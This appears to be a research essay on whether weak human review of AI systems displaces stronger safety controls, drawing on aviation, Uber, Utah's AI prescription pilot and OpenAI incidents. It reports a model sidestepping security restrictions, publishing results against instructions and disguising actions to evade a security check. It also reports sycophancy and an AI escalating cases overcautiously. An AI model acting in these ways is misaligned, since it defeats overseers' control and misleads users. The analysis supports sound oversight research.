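Something similar happened after the first crash. Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, agreed that the software needed changes, but in the meantime the FAA relied on an airworthiness directive, a binding order that told crews how to respond. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing and the FAA judged that the risk did not warrant more. An FAA office began reviewing the original assumptions in January 2019, and its managers still had the draft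 review when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the final dive. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash. Grounding would have been the obvious alternative in November if the FAA had trusted pilots less, so this is one of the clearer cases of a human backstop being used instead of a stronger control.

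Both investigations followed disasters. Investigators rarely write at length about a backstop that worked, or about an engineer who kept both the human and the second sensor. The cases therefore show that displacement happens and how, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

### Why each layer may relax

Engineers usually add layers of protection so that one will catch what another misses. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned whether adding guards always makes nuclear sites safer. He gives three reasons it might not. An added layer can introduce a failure that defeats the others, as when a new guard is working for the thieves. People may shirk because they expect someone else to do the work. And managers may take bigger risks because they feel better protected.

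The second of these matters most for weak review, because a weak layer adds so little that a small drop in effort elsewhere can cancel it out. Suppose the housing agency's testers catch 80 of every 100 errors before launch. A caseworker who catches a fifth of the rest leaves 16 errors, while a much better reviewer who catches four-fifths leaves four. If the testers relax because somebody will check the letters anyway, the totals change:

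| Errors testers catch, out of 100 | Left with no reviewer | Left with a weak reviewer (*d* = 20%) | Left with a strong reviewer (*d* = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 75 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 70 | 30 | 24 | 6 |

If hiring the weak reviewer lowers the number the testers catch from 80 to 75, the agency gains nothing, and any further drop leaves it worse off than before. With the strong reviewer, it would be better off even if the testers became much more careless.

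The safeguards in Uber's programme relied on one another. The software held back braking so that the operator could act. The operator was watching television in a car that had driven that route many times without hitting anyone. Her supervisors had cameras but relied largely on staff to report their own and each other's violations. The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to complacency, which also appeared in the simulator experiments on reliable automation.

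*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* defines "calibration debt" as the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Reliance rises with each satisfactory use, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper offers this as a framework and has no new data on how fast the gap grows.

A second person doesn't always make the first one relax. The NTSB thought a second operator would have helped to spot hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. That is plausible for two people in the same car, who can see whether the other is paying attention. A tester and a caseworker in different buildings can't see this, and each may overestimate how careful the other is. Sagan's argument is a reason to check for a drop in effort, but an agency can't use it to predict how large the drop will be.

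### Who takes the blame

Adding a human overseer can also change who is held responsible for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

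Shifting blame to a human reviewer can easily displace stronger controls. Suppose it would cost a supplier $50,000 to fix the foster-care error and $80,000 in compensation to leave it. The supplier has a financial reason to fix it. But if half of the blame moves to the agency because its caseworker signed the letters, the supplier would owe only $40,000 in compensation, which is less than the cost of the fix.

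The aftermath of the Tempe crash supports the first part of this argument better than the second. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

Uber still improved its safety controls. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on, programmed its system to account for people crossing mid-block, brought back the second operator, installed cameras that alert supervisors when a driver looks away for several seconds, and set up an independent safety department. Uber had strong reasons to act no matter who faced charges, because Arizona had suspended its testing and the death had attracted worldwide attention.

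A wrong refusal of housing benefit is unlikely to attract much attention. A manager can record it as the caseworker's mistake, send her on a course and never tell the supplier. Moral crumple zones are therefore more likely to weaken the incentive to repair when failures are small, scattered and easy to explain as human error. This is an inference from the incentives, and it can't be tested with the accident reports.

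### Whether voters settle for less

Experiments can test displacement more directly, because researchers can offer a weak measure to some people and not to others. The best-known examples come from climate policy. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax was lower when a weaker measure was also available, a default that would put households on green energy unless they opted out.

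Hagmann and colleagues think the default gave people false hope that they could tackle the problem without much cost. In line with this, support for the tax no longer fell when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. People still supported the default.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials on companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

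If the same holds for AI, an industry-wide promise to keep "a human in the loop" could weaken demands for testing or limits on use, even if the humans catch very little. The finding about officials is especially relevant because officials decide what an agency must do before launch. But these experiments measured stated preferences shortly after people read about a policy. Real campaigns last for years, which gives opponents time to point out that the weak measure isn't working.

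Weak measures don't always reduce people's efforts. In *Knowledge About Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some of their more than 650 participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those who learned of the proposal did more to offset their own emissions than those who did not, apparently because they saw it as a threat.

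The effect could be weaker in the AI case than in the carbon tax case, because a tax costs voters money and gives them a reason to welcome a cheap alternative, whereas a ban on automated refusals costs most of them little. It could also be stronger, because most people have a rough idea of what a green-energy default does, but few know how often a reviewer misses errors. They may assume that a person who checks every letter catches most of the mistakes.

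Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would describe the housing tool to three groups of voters and ask whether it should be allowed to refuse claims. The first group would hear nothing about a reviewer, the second would hear that a caseworker approves each letter, and the third would also hear that she misses four errors in five. If support for barring refusals was lower in the second group than in the other two, publishing the detection rate would be an easy way to keep weak review from displacing stronger controls.

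### When a weak measure leads to a stronger one

Research on policy sequencing suggests that weak measures can also make stronger ones easier to adopt later. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) argue in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* that support for renewable energy created industries that later backed carbon pricing. Pahle and colleagues (2018) use Germany and California in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* to show how early policies can remove obstacles to stricter ones, for instance by lowering the cost of clean technology.

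These cases have an advantage over survey experiments because they are real political histories. But they concentrate on places where policy became stricter, and places that adopted a mild measure and stopped there are easier to overlook. We also can't observe what California would have done without its early subsidies.

The sequence worked in these cases because the early policy reduced an obstacle to stronger policy. Subsidies gave solar companies a reason to lobby for more climate policy and the money to do it. A caseworker could have a comparable effect if the agency could see from her log which claims the tool gets wrong. A limit on refusals would then be easier to design, and its supporters would have evidence against a supplier who insisted the tool was accurate. Staged permits for driverless cars follow the same logic when they require developers to collect data with a safety driver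 first.

The caseworker changes none of this if nobody reads her log. She may even give the supplier and the agency a reason to support the weak arrangement, because the supplier can advertise human oversight and the agency can keep most of its savings. Both would lose out if a strict limit replaced her, so they have an incentive to praise her work but not to measure it.

How long the weak measure lasts also matters. After the Lion Air crash, the instructions to pilots were supposed to cover the time until Boeing changed the software. Moving from a weak control to a strong one in this way might have looked sensible if the new software had arrived before another crash. The second aircraft crashed less than five months after the first, with the software still unchanged.

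## What have recent early deployments with human review shown?

Utah's trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions uses human checks that are meant to be temporary, like the interim instructions to 737 MAX pilots. Physicians check every renewal at first, and the state will withdraw the checks in stages if the system proves safe. OpenAI has described two cases, one from 2025 and one from 2026, in which its tests missed a problem that showed up in use.

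We know about these cases mainly because the company or regulator responsible published an account, so they may not be typical. Nobody ran the same system without reviewers for comparison. The cases can show what people caught and how managers responded, but not how often review helps.

### How Utah plans to withdraw its physicians

In January 2026, Utah began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A licensed professional normally has to authorise a renewal, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited trial.

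A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system compares the bottle with her record at Surescripts, which shows what pharmacies have dispensed to her. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

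The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and it is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
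| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press accounts of these numbers differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* count patients rather than prescriptions.

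The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would mean reviewing at least 2,250. Physicians would have to review 250 renewals of blood thinners and similar drugs before the AI could renew those on its own. Under the contract, however, the first 250 patients could include hardly anyone who takes a blood thinner.

The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients averages between one and two per drug, although some patients renew several. Suppose a failure affects one renewal in 1,000 and physicians would notice it half the time. The discovery formula gives them a 12% chance of catching it at least once in 250 renewals. The next 1,000 renewals raise that to 46%, but phase two is an audit, so a patient may already have taken the pills by the time a physician catches the failure.

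The contract also lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. State officials later wrote that the system must show consistent safety before it can move to phase two, which ends full review. Outsiders still can't tell what result would fail to meet that condition.

### What the physicians caught

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

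The actual sample was small, but scaled up to 1,000 requests, the figures would look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician had doubts, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |

Without review, all 720 renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy, so the physicians made a difference, but it is harder to judge how much good they did. Two-thirds of the first physicians' interventions were unnecessary if the second physicians were right, but if the second physicians were too lenient, the first ones caught more than the 97% figure reflects.

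Doctronic also gave second physicians only the cases in which the first had doubts. A second reading could therefore raise the rate of agreement with the AI but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some, and the final figure could have been lower than 97%.

In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah also reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a reasonable standard for judgement calls, because the AI shouldn't be expected to match a physician more closely than another physician would. But agreement doesn't show that a decision is correct, since two physicians can overlook the same drug interaction.

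None of these figures measures the detection rate, the share of unsafe renewals that the physicians caught. The same agreement rate could occur with different detection rates. Suppose the 22 of 720 recommended renewals that neither physician accepted were all unsafe. The detection rate would be 100% if they were the only unsafe renewals, but 37% if there were 60 in total.

The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argues in a letter to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also warns of automation bias and wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. It asks the board to oppose unreviewed renewals until there is independently validated evidence of safety.

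The contract doesn't require Doctronic to measure what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. The physicians who produced the figures also work for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

The early results are still more informative than the evidence Doctronic had before launch, because the 91% figure comes from the task the AI will actually do, which is deciding whether patients should stay on drugs they have taken for years. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included both Doctronic founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study tested a different task, treating new complaints.

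### Records that nobody had to check

Like the caseworker without the payroll records, the Utah physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) explains what might be missing without a patient's full health record, which can include recent blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. The full record may show that a doctor stopped a drug at a recent visit even though the dispensing record still lists the prescription as active. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the AI may recommend the drug, and the physician may see nothing wrong.

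The office considered making access to these records a condition of the pilot. Under the strict version, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The office chose a softer version, under which Doctronic would recommend both but patients could decline and give a reason.

It argued that a strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also noted that pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills from dispensing records alone, that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that a licensed physician already reviewed every renewal in phase one.

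The last reason is a documented example of displacement, because the regulator cited the human reviewers as a reason not to adopt a stronger control that was available. But the reviewers were only one of several reasons, and the regulator might have made the same choice without them because it was worried about patients losing access.

The physicians' review is also temporary, but the memorandum doesn't limit the softer condition to phase one. If the system reaches phase three, most patients will have neither a physician's check before the drug is issued nor a guarantee that anyone has consulted their records.

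The drug list did not exclude every drug for which a patient's records matter, which weakens the argument about the list. The same memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results before the AI can renew certain blood thinners.

The office is more persuasive about the alternative. It says that in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with "limited individualized review" of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. It admits that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review these requests. But if this description is accurate, the old procedure is also weak review, and keeping the AI switched off would not guarantee a careful look at each patient.

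Waiting to deploy can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of them stopped taking their medicines because they couldn't get a renewal, and the office has no robust evidence yet that the pilot helps. Still, a fair comparison between deploying and waiting has to count patients who run out of pills as well as those who receive the wrong ones.

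### Why Utah did not suspend the pilot

The state had already relied on the physicians in April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on protecting patients, wrote in a letter that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It recommended suspending the pilot immediately until the two sides had discussed it further. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

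State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every decision. They added that they received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot.

The officials gave physician review as their reason for not suspending the pilot, which is stronger evidence of displacement than the memorandum. It doesn't prove that they would have suspended the pilot otherwise. More likely, the state would not have allowed the launch without physician review, much as Uber probably wouldn't have tested its car at 45 mph without an operator.

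The decision may have been right. If the physicians were as careful as those in an ordinary clinic, patients faced little extra risk while the state collected data. But officials had not published a detection rate to support this. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the office needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about the system's performance.

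That update reports no serious safety incidents and says the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring about the errors the physicians found. The state would learn of errors they missed only through a complaint or an injury that someone connected to the renewal, and drug regulators know that people rarely report those.

### Who prompted the stronger controls

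Utah strengthened the pilot, but few of the changes can be traced in the public documents to physicians reviewing individual renewals. Before launch, the state asked several clinical experts to review the drug list, and they had it remove some of the riskier drugs. After launch, members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised several that remained.

In response, the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and called the rest of its class unsuitable for the same reason. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and send any patient who reports one to a physician. Patients would also need to see a physician after about 90 days and have further reviews twice a year. Slides from the state confirm that it later removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

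These controls are stronger because they don't depend on a tired physician noticing a problem in a particular case. Blocking the AI from renewing flecainide prevents wrong renewals of that drug in phase three as well as phase one. Critics found the problem by reading a list, which took perhaps a few hours each, without having to wait for a patient on flecainide to ask for a refill.

Outside testers also tried to break the system and found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The information again came from people looking for failures rather than from people approving renewals.

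The main reported lesson from the physicians' reviews was that the AI was too careful. Physicians considered 31% of its escalations for clinical reasons overcautious. The state calls overcaution "good" in its slides, but Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals.

Fewer needless escalations would help patients and free up physicians' time. But needless escalations are easier to spot than wrong approvals. A physician reviewing an escalated case knows that the AI flagged a possible problem and can judge whether the concern was justified. In an approved case, the AI has flagged nothing, so she has to notice any problem herself. If Doctronic tunes the system on feedback from both kinds of case, the errors physicians miss will push it towards approving too much.

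The dispute also led the state to examine who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and it limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions.

The contract is less strict about the clinicians named on prescriptions. The state agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI and serves only as the "named prescriber", with no direct patient contact. This protects clinicians from blame for decisions they didn't make, but it also means a prescription can carry a clinician's name when no human has judged whether the patient should have the drug.

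The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so the state had not rushed to withdraw the physicians. It had also set up a working group with the medical board. But the wider programme kept growing. The state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new healthcare pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme also covered pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

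### OpenAI's testers and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI soon went back to the previous version.

Before the release, people inside the company had tried the model by hand. Like the caseworker, they could look at the system's behaviour before the public saw it, though they were reviewing a whole release rather than single answers. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off".

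OpenAI says that its automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model tested for it.

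The favourable user data were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people often like being agreed with and a sycophantic model can score well for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably made the sycophancy worse. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the flattery.

The testers had the evidence and noticed something, which are two of the four steps needed to stop a failure. The process failed at the other two, when someone had to trust the testers' impression over the numbers and act on it. OpenAI could have improved its chances of stopping the failure by giving its existing testers the power to delay a release.

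According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a second-hand summary of the company's account, OpenAI later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good. The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release.

Blocking releases because testers feel uneasy may delay some updates that would have turned out to be fine. OpenAI's account doesn't show how often testers raise such false alarms, so we can't calculate whether the harm from them would outweigh the benefit of catching bad updates. But delaying an update by a few days does little harm compared with releasing a bad one to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

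The case offers little support for the idea that weak human oversight displaces stronger controls. OpenAI didn't have a sycophancy test, which would have been a stronger control. But it seems to have trusted its measurements more than its testers, and nothing suggests that it left the test out because it trusted the testers to notice sycophancy.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's second case concerns a model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company first gave the model to a limited group of its own staff, monitored it, and found failures that the tests before deployment had missed.

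Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a security restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it disguised its actions to get past an automated security check.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work. The disclosure did little harm, and others credited the model for the idea. But it shows that people can't fully undo some actions, even if they discover them quickly.

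The incidents also exposed a weakness in asking people to approve an AI's actions one at a time. Many AI assistants block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something the user would refuse. A person who approves single steps can miss where the sequence is heading.

The company paused access to the model and made several changes:

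- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added an automated monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The test also used failures OpenAI already knew about, so it can't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of failure.

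The company restored limited access and wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is a good sign, but as with an empty log in the benefits office, some may have gone undetected.

This is the clearest case of early use leading to stronger controls. Staff saw a failure that no test had targeted, OpenAI stopped the deployment, and engineers built safeguards against that kind of failure before resuming. The company credits limited, monitored access. It doesn't say whether a person or software first noticed each incident, so the case supports cautious early deployment more clearly than it supports human review.

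The setting was also unusually favourable. The users worked for the company that built the model, so they didn't have to send reports from an agency to a supplier. OpenAI could pause access without cutting off any customers. A benefits office that has dismissed half its caseworkers can't switch its tool off so easily, even if its remaining staff report everything they see.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user still reviews what happened and can let the model continue if she thinks the alarm was false. This is easier than approving every step, because the monitor has already picked out the suspicious sessions. But if most alarms are false, she may get used to dismissing them. OpenAI says it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it hasn't published how often users dismiss alarms or how often they are wrong to do so.

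## When does the gain from weak review outweigh the displacement?

Utah's officials cited their reviewing physicians as a reason not to impose a stronger safeguard, while OpenAI's limited trial among its own staff led to new safeguards. A benefits agency that hires a caseworker can't know in advance which effect she will have, but it can work out how much displacement would cancel out the benefit of the errors she stops.

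### The break-even point

Suppose the agency will launch its housing tool in any case and only has to decide whether a caseworker should check the results. Four numbers matter:

- *d* is the share of the tool's failures that she catches.
- *D* is the share that a stronger control would catch.
- *s* is the probability that the agency would adopt the stronger control if it had no caseworker.
- *q* is the fraction by which her presence cuts that probability. If *s* is 50% and *q* is 20%, the probability falls to 40%.

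Without her, the expected share of failures caught is *sD*. With her, the agency adopts the stronger control with probability *s*(1 − *q*). She catches *d* of the failures either way, and the control, if there is one, catches *D* of those she misses. The expected share is then *d* + *s*(1 − *q*)*D*(1 − *d*). Subtracting *sD* gives her net contribution:

net gain = *d* − *sD*(*d* + *q* − *qd*)

This assumes that catches are independent, so the control is no better or worse at catching the failures she misses than at catching the rest. The gain is zero when

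*q* = *d*(1 − *sD*) / (*sD*(1 − *d*))

If she catches 15% of failures and the stronger control would catch 80%, the results per 100 failures are:

| Chance of the stronger control without her (*s*) | Extra failures caught if she displaces nothing | Break-even *q* | Extra failures caught if she displaces it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 | 203% | 7 |
| 50% | 9 | 26% | −25 |
| 80% | 5.4 | 10% | −49 |

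If the break-even is above 100%, displacement can't cancel the gain. When *s* is 10%, the agency would catch only eight failures in 100 on average without her, so she is an improvement even if she rules out the stronger control completely. This holds whenever *d* is greater than *sD*, which here means *s* is below about 19%.

If *s*, the chance of the stronger control, is 80%, she does net harm by lowering it below 72%. A few officials feeling slightly less urgency could lower it that much.

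### Why the balance shifts after launch

Until someone notices that the tool counts foster-care allowances as wages, nobody can write a test for that error. The chance of a control aimed at it is close to zero, so the caseworker's review displaces almost nothing. Once the agency knows about the error, a developer could block it with a simple rule, and *s* might rise to 80%. Her review then helps overall only if it barely reduces the chance that somebody writes the rule.

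The case for weak review is therefore strongest while no stronger control is available, and it weakens as people identify the failure modes. An agency could at first gain from a caseworker's review and later lose from it, even if she does the same job throughout.

However, some stronger controls don't require anyone to know how the tool fails. For example, the agency could launch the tool without letting it refuse claims. This limit may be easier to impose at launch, while ministers are paying attention and experienced staff can still decide claims by hand. If so, *s* is already high at launch, and displacement is a risk even while the tool is new.

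### When the reviewer leads to wider use

So far the number of claims has been fixed, but the agency might use the tool on more of them because it has a caseworker to point to. Suppose her presence increases the number of claims by a fraction *g*. The tool then makes 1 + *g* times as many failures, and she misses 1 − *d* of them. Leaving the stronger control aside, more failures get through than before once (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) exceeds 1, or

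*g* > *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *d* at 15%, an expansion of about 18% cancels the gain from review. If the tool gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, it will get 59 of 1,180 wrong, and the reviewer will miss about 50 of those 59. If *s* is 50% and she also displaces a tenth of that chance, an expansion of about 10% cancels the gain.

Her detection rate may not stay at 15% either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the limit on her time as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the reviewer time available. A caseworker with 67 hours for 1,000 claims can spend four minutes on each. If the agency doubles the claims without hiring anyone, she can spend only two minutes on each.

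If her detection rate also halves, she still catches between seven and eight errors but misses about 92 instead of 42. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. The agency would see the same number of corrections as before and might conclude that the expansion had gone well.

The 18% threshold also holds only if the extra claims would otherwise have had no errors. In the first housing example, staff working by hand got 30 of every 1,000 claims wrong. With *d* at 15% and no false overrides, the reviewed tool gets 42.5 wrong, so each extra 1,000 claims adds 12.5 errors and the threshold rises to 60%. If the old procedure produced more errors than the reviewed tool, expanding the tool's use would reduce errors.

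Some evidence suggests that people accept AI more readily when a human has a say. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) gave people forecasting tasks with money at stake and found them considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. But these participants were choosing a tool for themselves, unlike claimants, whose agency chooses it for them.

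*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,488 Swiss residents in the summer of 2023 about seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. On average, only 6.7% thought it best to let an AI decide alone, while another 26.1% preferred an AI decision that a human always checks. Adding a checker could therefore raise support for AI decisions from 7% to 33%.

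Growth in deployment close to that size would far exceed the 18% threshold. But people's preferences don't directly determine how many claims an agency automates. Most of the other respondents wanted a human to make the decision, with or without AI advice, so a token checker might not have satisfied them.

### When the tool launches only because of the reviewer

If the agency would not have launched the tool without a caseworker, it has to compare the reviewed tool with the old procedure. The 7.5 errors she stops per 1,000 claims don't count as a benefit, because without her the agency would not be using the tool. The reviewed tool makes 12.5 more errors per 1,000 claims than the old procedure.

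The launch reduces errors only if her detection rate exceeds 1 − *p*₀/*p*, where *p* is the tool's failure rate and *p*₀ is the error rate of the old procedure. In the housing example, that threshold is 1 − 30/50, or 40%. Faster payments might still justify a launch with a lower detection rate, but the agency would be accepting more errors in exchange.

Often nobody knows whether the agency would have launched the tool without her. If the probability that it would have done so is *r*, the expected number of errors without her is 50*r* + 30(1 − *r*). This equals the reviewed tool's 42.5 when *r* is 62.5%, so she reduces expected errors only if *r* is higher than that. Most ministers would probably be less likely than that to approve the unreviewed launch of an untested tool that refuses housing benefit.

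### When review makes a stronger control more likely

The caseworker can also make the stronger control more likely, in which case *q* is negative. For example, the agency might agree to pay for a payroll check only after seeing in her log that the tool keeps misreading allowances.

Suppose the agency has a 50% chance of adopting the stronger control without her, and her reassuring presence lowers it to 35%. That is a *q* of 30%, slightly past the break-even point. But she also has a 53% chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure at least once in 5,000 claims. If the agency responds to half of such discoveries by adopting a control it would otherwise have gone without, the chance rises to about 52%, which offsets the displacement. Together, she and the control then catch about ten more failures in 100 than the agency would expect to catch without her.

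Learning can help most when *s* is low, because *s* then has more room to rise. If her log raises the chance of a stronger control from 10% to 30%, her net contribution rises from about 14 to 27 failures in 100.

These gains come late, because the control protects only the families who apply after the discovery. The gains also disappear if nobody records or reads her corrections.

### False overrides and staff time

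The formula leaves out the correct decisions that the caseworker spoils. Let *h* be the number of false overrides per failure of the tool, and suppose she makes them whether or not there is a stronger control. The break-even becomes

*q* = (*d*(1 − *sD*) − *h*) / (*sD*(1 − *d*))

In the first housing example, the reviewer wrongly overrode two of 1,000 decisions while the tool made 50 errors, so *h* is 0.04. Those two mistakes lower the break-even from 26% to 15% when *s* is 50%, and from 10% to under 3% when *s* is 80%. If developers then cut the tool's errors from 50 to 20 and she still makes two false overrides, *h* rises to 0.1. When *s* is 50%, she now does slight net harm even if she displaces nothing.

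An estimate of two false overrides in 1,000 may be too low. *EduPanel* (2026) tested education experts on an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, but also with 10% of the correct outputs. If every disagreement led reviewers to fix a wrong output or spoil a correct one, review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But the experts often disagreed with an output without revising their own ratings, so these percentages probably overstate both how many errors they would fix and how many correct outputs they would spoil.

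Whether review is worthwhile also depends on staff time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time spent checking with the time lost to missed errors in an experiment where one AI reviews another's drafts. Each lookup took three minutes, and each missed error wasted ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes and caught every error, so it saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained one.

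Suppose a wrong housing decision also takes ten hours to correct. The caseworker spends 67 hours reviewing 1,000 claims and catches 7.5 errors, which saves 75 hours, so the review is barely worth doing. If the agency had a 50% chance of adopting the stronger control anyway, she catches only 4.5 additional errors on average, because the control would have dealt with some of the same errors. She then spends 67 hours to save 45, before counting any displacement.

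A very quick check can save more time overall than a careful one. In the same experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of errors, and three lookups caught 48%. With errors in 5% of drafts, one lookup saved about four minutes per draft compared with checking everything, and more than that compared with checking nothing. This result concerns an AI reviewer, and people may not choose their lookups as well. But it suggests that an agency limited to weak review should at least make it fast.

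### Harm that nobody can undo

Counting every failure equally can hide the worst ones. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Oversight can lower one while raising the other.

Suppose that 49 of the tool's 50 errors delay a payment and one leads to an eviction. The caseworker catches 15% of the delays but only 5% of the evictions, which arise from complicated claims. The stronger control would catch 80% of both. With *s* at 50% and *q* at 20%, the expected changes per 1,000 claims are:

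| Outcome | Change because of the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Delayed payments | 1.08 fewer |
| Evictions | 0.046 more |

The reviewer reduces the total number of errors but causes about one extra eviction in every 22,000 claims. Her review is worth having only if the agency considers an eviction less than 23 times as bad as a delayed payment, a judgment few people would accept.

Irreversible harm also weakens the argument from learning, because the agency can't make up for the failures a weak reviewer misses before she catches one.

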